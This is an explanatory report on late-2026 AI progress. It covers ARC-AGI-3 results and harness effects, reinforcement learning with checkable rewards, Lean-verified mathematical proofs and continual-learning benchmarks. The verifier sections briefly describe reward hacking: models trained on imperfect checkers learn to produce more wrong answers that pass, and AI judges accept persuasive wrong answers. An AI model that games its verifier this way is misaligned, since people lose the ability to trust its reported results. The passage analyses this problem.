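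### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.50%. Two later models scored lower, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays from these two models. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written solution for each game, and a person then checked the findings.

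The most common failure was seeing what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player turns a bucket and dips it in paint to copy a target picture. Opus 4.7 had found the key that turns the bucket by its fourth step and had seen another key apply the paint by its sixth. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook the games for others from their training data. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about combining keys, for the arcade game Breakout and spent its moves testing rules that did not apply. References to Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and several other games appeared across the replays.

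Sometimes a model won a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The next level required matching and pushing shapes, and Opus 4.7 built on that assumption and never recovered.

ARC Prize thinks the two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory, often a false one, and acted on it with confidence. GPT-5.5 produced more ideas, including right ones, but did not commit to any. In the game ar25 it correctly described a mirror effect and then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. (The standard test did not return GPT-5.5's reasoning, so ARC Prize studied it in a separate run that asked the model to explain itself more.)

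The harness may partly explain this. OpenAI later found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, which would likely make the model keep reconsidering what the game was. Lost memory is a less likely explanation for Opus 4.7's errors, since its wrong theories lasted from one level to the next.

### Two harness comparisons

OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* in July 2026, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The result puzzled the company because the same model had finished Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics. Its researchers read the replays and found two causes in the harness. The harness deleted the model's reasoning, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them. It also used rolling truncation, which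 removed the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

That limit leaves room for only about forty boards, because each board has 4,096 cells. A single long level can take a person fifty actions, so a model could lose access to the beginning of a level before finishing it.

OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, as it does in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. It reasoned for less time before each move, since it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch, and it followed more consistent strategies. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Scores on the public games are also a poor measure of a model's absolute level, since anyone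 can train on them. The difference between the scores is more reliable, because any advantage from training would have helped the same model in both runs.

In September, ARC Prize ran its own similar comparison with OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, this time on the semi-private games. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing context, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it responds.

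| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

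Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, and the higher-scoring run also cost less. With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly affected the score. Astra got 96.7% with effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. At that setting there should be little or no private reasoning to keep, so most of the benefit probably came from the better record of past moves. ARC Prize did not test the two features separately, so this is a guess.

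Oddly, in the Standard column, Astra scored much higher with reasoning effort set to none than with it set to low. ARC Prize does not explain why. With effort set to none, Astra may have reasoned in its visible reply, which the harness carried forward, while at low effort some of that reasoning may have moved into private reasoning, which the harness deleted.

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. It now describes performance as closer to all or nothing, with a leading model playing about as efficiently as a person once it has worked out the rules. An independent system in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) fits this pattern. In one run on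 the public games, it failed 40 of 183 levels and finished the other 143 with a median of 77% of the human action count.

People are still much cheaper. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### The notation and tools Astra made for itself

Replays from the Standard harness show that Astra's notes recorded objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact code it made up for each game. In s5i5, where the player adjusts coloured mechanisms of different lengths, one plan included "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which means lengthen the colour-8 mechanism to 3 and shorten the colour-10 one to 2. In another game, Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to track the turn, the player's position and direction, and what the player was carrying. It wrote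 that note at frame 708, long after the early boards would have filled the context window. Other models write notes too, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes this harness, which adds a searchable log of past play to a simple coding agent. The agent can look up old moves, so the log does not have to be in its context. With other models on the public games, the harness came within 2 to 4 points of the strongest earlier harness while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens.

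With these tools, Astra built a small software library for some of the games. In tu93, a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added programs for the combat rules and the moving guards, and another that compared its predictions with what the game did. Astra wrote these parts itself for a game it had not seen before, while people had to write the equivalent parts for the General Problem Solver. ARC Prize cautions that results from this harness are not comparable with those of its human testers, because the testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

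Giving a model ready-made tools can make it perform worse than letting it improvise. ARC Prize (2026) describes the winner of its first mid-competition prize, an entry by Tufa Labs that uses a small open model and a live Python session. The team found that hand-made tools hurt its results and that the model did better when it improvised. Its harness drops the oldest messages, as the official one did, but this may do less damage in Tufa Labs' harness because the state of the game is stored in Python variables outside the context.

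### What the two Astra scores measure

Many people read the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% as ability that the Standard harness had hidden. The strongest evidence for this is that the Provider Adapter contains nothing about the games. It preserves the model's observations and reasoning, but the model still has to find the solution. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with the same kind of settings, on easier games, so the settings alone do not produce a high score. The comparison with people also supports this reading. Human testers remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and someone who forgot it and had to rely on notes would probably do badly at these games too.

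ARC Prize still thinks the lower score matters. The Standard harness supplies all the information needed to win, and the foundation believes that should be enough for a future AGI. Deciding what to remember is part of solving a problem, and Astra lost more than a third of the available score when it had to do this through its own notes. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, so the 99.9% partly reflects how engineers designed the model and its memory to fit each other. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes that score to "an assembled system".

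The foundation's original objection, made in *ARC-AGI-3*, was that harnesses built around particular games mostly contain human insight into those games. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around a few public games, then tested them on games the researchers had not seen. On a version of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The objection hardly applies to the Provider Adapter, which uses general features that any developer can switch on. *ARC-AGI-3* also predicted that companies would build the best general ideas from harnesses into their own products, just as step-by-step reasoning began as an outside technique and became a built-in feature.

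On balance, the higher score is better evidence of whether Astra can learn unfamiliar rules, and the lower score is better evidence of how well it keeps its own records when the software gives it little help. Someone choosing a product will care more about the higher score, unless they plan to run the model in software that discards its reasoning. Measuring progress over time requires scores from the same harness. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the two figures came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% in about two months, which is still a very large gain.

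### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it held to this position after Astra's result. Its definition of AGI covers every skill that people can learn, whereas the games sample only a narrow range in a fixed format. Each game has deterministic rules and a definite, reachable goal, while real problems often have neither. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the foundation, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation is now considering how to test AI systems for open-ended innovation and self-improvement.

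Training on similar material may also have raised the scores. The foundation believes that developers' models were trained, intentionally or not, on large amounts of material resembling its two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. It cites a Google model that used those benchmarks' colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. A developer could also generate thousands of games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3 and train on them. The semi-private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes this harder, but outside testers cannot see what a company trained on.

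Other companies' models have since reached similar scores. As of 22 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list does not name the harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter run, so these figures should not be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

The lower part of the list is more informative about generality. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which consist of static puzzles with worked examples, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3. A system that can find a rule from given examples evidently is not guaranteed to be able to find the examples for itself, though an unhelpful harness may have lowered some of these scores.

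The games no longer distinguish the top models from one another, and a perfect score is a limited guide to everyday use. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had the intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work.

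## Training models to reason, search and check their answers

A harness can preserve a model's reasoning from one move to the next, but the quality of that reasoning depends mostly on training. Since late 2024, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) using problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known numerical answers and coding tasks with test suites. With this method, nobody has to show the model how to reach the answer.

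### Learning from checked attempts

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a widely used version of the method in 2024 under the name group relative policy optimisation. One round goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of *G* separate attempts at the same problem.
2. A verifier gives each attempt a reward r_i, usually 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The procedure calculates how far each attempt beat the group: A_i = (r_i − group average) / group standard deviation.
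4. It changes the weights so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

In simplified form, the change in the weights θ is

Δθ ∝ (1/G) Σ A_i · ∇ log π_θ(attempt_i | problem)

Here π_θ is the probability that the model writes that attempt, and ∇ gives the direction to move the weights to raise that probability fastest. The full version also limits how much the model can change in one round.

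Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets A = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes every step in a right attempt more likely, including the useless ones, but over thousands of problems it mainly reinforces the habits that often lead to right answers. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that a model trained this way, without worked examples, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. Its reasoning became much longer, and it started rechecking its own steps.

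If all eight attempts fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that is right 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 66% of rounds, and one that is right 0.1% of the time will do so in more than 99%. Developers therefore need problems that the model already solves sometimes.

### Spending more computation on one problem

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses when someone runs it, rather than during training. The simplest way to use more of it is to let the model reason for longer. In an extreme case reported in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, while Google's Deep Think system used 138,000 on the same one. That puzzle did not need the extra tokens, but on harder ones a model can use them to try an idea, find the fault and start again.

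A *refinement loop* organises this into a cycle of proposing, testing and revising. In two of the competition entries that Chollet and colleagues describe, a language model generates many candidate programs for a puzzle, written in Python in one entry and in plain English in the other. The system then runs the candidates on the puzzle's worked examples and identifies their errors, repeating the cycle until a program reproduces every example. The company Poetiq built a loop around Gemini 3 Pro that raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

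A loop can also revise a network's weights. The Tiny Recursive Model has only 7 million weights, compared with many billions in leading language models. It improves its answer in up to 16 steps, and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies the same idea to unsolved problems. It keeps a store of programs, uses a language model to change some of the better ones, scores the results automatically and adds the best to the store. The stored programs improve while the language model's weights stay the same. One of its programs multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. Genewein and colleagues also credit it with improvements to chip circuits in production.

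### The arithmetic of checking

These loops all depend on their verifier. If a model is right 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one right answer in 50 tries is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A perfect verifier would pick out a right answer whenever there was one, so the model and verifier together would succeed about 92% of the time.

Now suppose that the verifier also passes 5% of wrong answers. If *p* is the chance that an attempt is right and *f* is the share of wrong answers the verifier passes, the share of accepted answers that are right is

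p / (p + (1 − p)·f)

assuming that it passes every right answer. With both at 5%, this comes to 51%. More attempts don't help, because they add wrong acceptances as fast as right ones.

| Model right | Wrong answers passed | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 51% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.25% | 29% |

Harder problems need stricter verifiers. A verifier that is good enough for homework is nearly useless for research, where almost every attempt is wrong. If two verifiers each pass 5% of wrong answers, only 0.25% of wrong answers would pass both, provided the verifiers' errors are independent.

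The puzzle examples in ARC-AGI are an imperfect verifier of this kind, since a program can reproduce all of them and still implement the wrong rule. Training on imperfect rewards makes the problem worse, because a wrong answer that the verifier accepts earns the same reward as a correct one. The model therefore learns to produce more such answers, and *f* rises. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) treat this as a limit on how far a system can improve by learning from its own output.

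Mathematics has an unusually strict verifier in Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs as code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small core program, the kernel, checks every step against basic logical axioms. The kernel could have a bug, so programmers have written separate versions in other languages, and a false proof would have to pass every version.

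Translating a proof into Lean is laborious. The ratio of the formal proof's length to the human proof's length is called the de Bruijn factor, and it is suspected to be very large in theoretical computer science (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). Earlier translations of major proofs needed teams of volunteers. AI systems now do much of this work, so they can search for a proof and check it without waiting for a person.

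### From test problems to open ones

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reissued Tier 4 in June 2026 with 43 problems. Faulty answers may have lowered the early models' scores by a few points, but they cannot explain a rise of more than 90 points.

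The answers to those problems were already known. AI's performance on open problems is harder to judge, because announcements seldom include the number of failed attempts. In one trial that had a fixed budget and counted failures, AI solved 2 of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. Whether they can is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Genewein and colleagues specify that the result concerns the forced version, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The official prize statement allows such a force. According to *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, an AFP report of 20 November in Gulf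 News, mathematicians thought the proof looked correct but had not fully vetted it.

OpenAI's announcement included a written proof and a Lean proof. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the two proofs do not correspond. The theorem may still be true, but the Lean check is not evidence that the written argument is sound.

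OpenAI followed this on 6 October with 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Quanta Magazine counted 377 results among them, most from a single prompt, according to Torres. OpenAI warned that those without a Lean proof could contain errors. Even the Lean proofs need careful checking. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said on 12 November that nobody had yet run the strictest tests on many of them.

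One of the October results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which is the most famous open problem in mathematics. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he never expected to see even the weaker version proved in his lifetime. The full hypothesis followed six weeks later.

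### What checkers have confirmed about the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

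On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions. He released it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Eight days earlier, in a post about OpenAI's results, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any such code.

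Code can prove a theorem that only looks like the famous one, so the formal statement has to be checked against what mathematicians mean. In this case, the statement of the hypothesis was already public in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, well before anyone had a proof (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*). Two comparison tools confirmed that the new theorem matches that statement.

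Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he compiled all 175,187 files of the code.

Rubinstein found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions. This matters because a proof can compile while assuming the difficult part. When the organisation Axiom Math announced an extension of the method on 29 November, its code relied on three outside axioms. According to *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech-language article on Root.cz, someone still has to confirm that these axioms match the published theorems they stand for.

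An incorrect proof could pass by exploiting a bug in Lean's kernel, but nanoda, a separately written kernel, also accepted this proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities used further checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct the day after the announcement.

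Rubinstein ran his checks with Anthropic's Claude Code, which would be a concern if they were the only checks. But he published the scripts, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately reached the same result. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed six kernels. The shorter proof also helps explain the confusing figure of more than 250,000 pages in the news coverage. Alpöge had given that length for the written argument, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later called it a joke.

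The formal proof is therefore about as well checked as any proof can be. The Clay Institute has not accepted it for the prize, because its rules normally require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny.

Claude had expert help with the proof. In an account quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he was combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right comparison with the real problem. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced" him and proposed a central choice in the construction. Quanta describes months of repeated, expert-guided work. A person also guided Claude to a result about the zeta function's zeros, which Anthropic announced in August and which came out of an earlier request to prove the hypothesis. The paper's named author is Claude (2026), but Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided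 the investigation. In both cases a person chose the direction, which is part of what a general problem-solver should do for itself.

### New ability, or better use of old ability?

In 2025, researchers argued over whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. The trained models beat their base models at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them when given hundreds of attempts.

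A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, for an average of 96%. The trained model averages only 50%, because it never solves B. Training has made the model much more useful when it gets one attempt, but has narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

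Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied that many of the base models' successes were lucky. A competition answer is often a whole number, so a model given hundreds of attempts may reach it through faulty reasoning. When they counted an attempt only if the reasoning was also correct, the trained model stayed ahead at every *k* on the AIME problems. They used another AI model to judge the reasoning, and it can make mistakes too. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual and on more kinds of task. It learned to solve some puzzles that the base model failed in every attempt. So the Tsinghua result held for the training studied there but was not a general limit.

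Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, raised a different doubt by testing reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. The puzzles, which included the Tower of Hanoi and a river crossing, were much like the ones Newell and his colleagues gave to GPS. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size accuracy fell to zero. The models also reasoned for less time as the puzzles approached that size, although they had tokens left. Giving them the solution method barely helped.

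Alex Lawsen's reply began as a joke, but one of its objections is serious. Some of the larger river puzzles have no solution, and Apple's test marked the models wrong for failing to find one. Lawsen also pointed out that a tower of *n* disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so writing out a solution can exceed the model's output limit. Models did well when he asked for a program to generate the moves. Small, steady errors would also produce a sudden collapse. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has a 36% chance of completing the 1,023 moves for ten disks, and practically none of completing the 32,767 for fifteen. Such errors don't explain why the models reduced their effort, which remains the more interesting part of Apple's result.

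Later results rule out the strongest sceptical reading, that these systems only repeat familiar patterns. Such a system would not have cleared FrontierMath Tier 4 or learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The results do not directly settle the Tsinghua question, since companies haven't published matching pass@k tests for the base models behind these systems, but they make the distinction between new and old ability look less important. If a proof needs 20 steps and a base model gets each right 10% of the time, its chance of completing the proof in one attempt is one in a hundred billion billion. If training raises the rate to 90% per step, the chance becomes 12%. The trained model can then solve a problem that the base model would never have solved in practice, even though none of the steps is new to it.

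### Work that no program can check

Chollet and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that AI systems could reliably automate a type of task if their training data covered the necessary knowledge and the results could be verified. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, similarly expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", in a post that thezvi quotes. A business strategy, a history essay or a decision about which research question to pursue can't be definitively tested, or can be tested only years later.

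The gains might reach such work in three ways. First, reasoning habits learned in mathematics may carry over by themselves. Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Those trained by reinforcement learning generally kept or improved their abilities in other areas, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some. The same pattern appeared in a controlled trial where both kinds of training used only mathematics problems. This is encouraging, but the models were fairly small, and the researchers could measure only areas with scorable answers.

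Developers can also use a second model as the judge, often with a written list of criteria. Like any imperfect verifier, the judge accepts some wrong answers. These tend to be persuasive, and training produces more of them.

The remaining option is to find real outcomes that can serve as verifiers. Ding and Wang point to commerce, where it is possible to check whether a payment cleared or a shipment arrived. The argument suits their employer, Alibaba, which runs online marketplaces. It is still plausible for purchasing and logistics, though a completed payment is weak evidence that the purchase was wise.

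There is some evidence that AI models can find real faults in ordinary mathematical prose without a formal verifier, although certifying that no faults remain is harder. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in it with the help of AI models. Masullo himself has said the draft is far from ready.

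Mathematicians also still have to explain why the Riemann result is true, and Lean cannot check their explanations. In Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers says that a computer's verification of the proof does not yet mean he understands it. Rubinstein's explanatory draft of 22 November, written with three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still depends on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Others have since produced AI-assisted accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but Root.cz reported on 1 December that no full independent human review had taken place. The 76,000-line version passed Rubinstein's checks in only a day because a program could test every line.

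## Learning after training and remembering for the long term

Proving a hard theorem usually makes a mathematician better at mathematics, but it does not improve a language model, because the model's weights stay fixed after training. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after the main training, without the loss of earlier skills.

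Companies could keep training a model on its own work, but they mostly don't change its weights after release. Further training tends to overwrite what the network has already learned, and it invalidates earlier checks. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is the loss of its certification, because every benchmark report, security review and integration test applies to one exact set of weights. IBM's Gabe Goodhart makes a similar point in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, and adds that a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users.

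### How new training overwrites old skills

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the overwriting in 1989, and researchers now usually call it catastrophic forgetting. A model with only two weights is enough to show it. Suppose it predicts the price of sending a parcel:

price = w₁ × kilograms + w₂ × express

Here "express" is 1 for an express parcel and 0 for an ordinary one. The first task is to learn that an ordinary 1 kg parcel costs €1. Starting from zero, training raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0. The second task is to learn that an express 1 kg parcel costs €3. The model predicts €1, which is €2 too low. w₁ and w₂ affect this prediction equally, so training raises each by 1.

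| Stage | w₁ | w₂ | Ordinary parcel (correct: €1) | Express parcel (correct: €3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first task | 1 | 0 | €1 | €1 |
| After the second task | 2 | 1 | €2 | €3 |
| After the second task, with w₁ protected | 1 | 2 | €1 | €3 |

The model has learned the express price and forgotten the ordinary one, although the last row shows that two weights are enough for both. The second task contained no ordinary parcels, so training on it did not penalise the change to w₁. A language model has billions of weights, and each can contribute to many skills.

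DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation (2017) protects the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. While the network learns a new task B, the procedure minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_(A,i))²

L_B is the usual penalty for errors on task B. θ_i is the current value of weight *i*, and θ*_(A,i) is its value after training on the earlier task A. F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the answers on task A depend on that weight, and λ sets how strongly the formula protects task A. In the parcel example, F is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. The formula therefore holds w₁ at 1 and lets w₂ rise to 2, which gives both prices correctly.

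Another remedy, replay, mixes old examples with the new ones. It would reach the same two weights here, but it requires keeping or regenerating old data. Elastic weight consolidation doesn't need old data, but it scores each weight separately and so fails to protect skills that depend on combinations of weights. It also resists necessary changes. For example, if the ordinary price rises to €2, the formula pulls the prediction back towards €1.

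*CLaaS* (2026) cites a study by Luo and colleagues that found that forgetting in language models gets worse as the models get larger.

### Notes and retrieval outside the model

The most common substitute for updating a model's weights is to rely on written notes and retrieval. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this helps. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers these quirks needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

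The researchers ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every question. They then calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%.

| How the system remembers | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
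| Full history in the context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Notes written by the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| Full history in the context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Automatic retrieval (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Playbook of lessons (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notes written by the model | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |
| Full history in the context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15 |
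| Notes written by the model | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | $13 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results are more mixed than that, since Mem0 matched the full history with GPT-5.4, and notes did slightly better with Gemini. The results show more clearly that no system achieved much more than a quarter of the possible improvement. On the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, the top gain is 24.1%, shared by the full history and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Agents often stuck to an early mistake after feedback had shown it to be wrong, and saved notes preserved outdated beliefs. The models date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

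*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tests newer models on longer professional jobs. It has 120 tasks of five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of an open-source processor. The agent first lists the later bug fixes that affect the team's chip. It then reuses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, support a security review and write notices for customers.

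The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of levels with one submission each. With feedback and a second submission it passed 47.7%, and it finished all five levels in 28 tasks. Its pass rate fell from 86% at the first level to 23% at the fifth, but every level it never reached counted as a failure, so the drop does not mean its memory was failing. After passing one level, it passed the next between 66% and 85% of the time, with no steady decline. The exam has no run in which the agent's memory is wiped between tasks, so the effect of the retained experience can't be measured.

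Learning stored in written instructions can also be lost. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One of them, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. It improved results on financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain when it rewrote the instructions for biology.

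### How much work fits in a million tokens

A long enough context window would remove the need to choose what to save. Some models can now take in about a million tokens, but the faster the work produces text, the sooner it reaches that limit.

A person reading 250 words a minute gets through 15,000 words an hour, or about 20,000 tokens at three-quarters of a word per token. An eight-hour day comes to 160,000 tokens, so the window holds

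1,000,000 / 160,000 = 6.25 working days

A year of 230 working days would need about 37 such windows. An agent that takes in 100,000 new tokens an hour, for example from code and error logs, would fill a window in ten hours. In *Continual Learning Exam*, Claude Code with Opus 5 used 521 million tokens in 59 hours, or 8.8 million an hour. Much of that is probably the same context counted again at every turn, so it is not a reliable measure of how much new material the agent took in per hour.

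Keeping the full history in context produced the highest gain in *Continual Learning Bench*, despite the drawbacks of a long context, but a model doesn't necessarily use the available text well. Asawa and colleagues looked separately at the first question after each change in the environment, where a system has to transfer what it learned before. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no gain on these questions. Most of its improvement came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

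### Small added modules

Another approach is to freeze the original weights and train a small set of added weights. The best-known version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B and A together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Removing the added weights restores the original model exactly. *CLaaS* cites work by Biderman and colleagues (2024) showing that training added weights in this way reduces forgetting.

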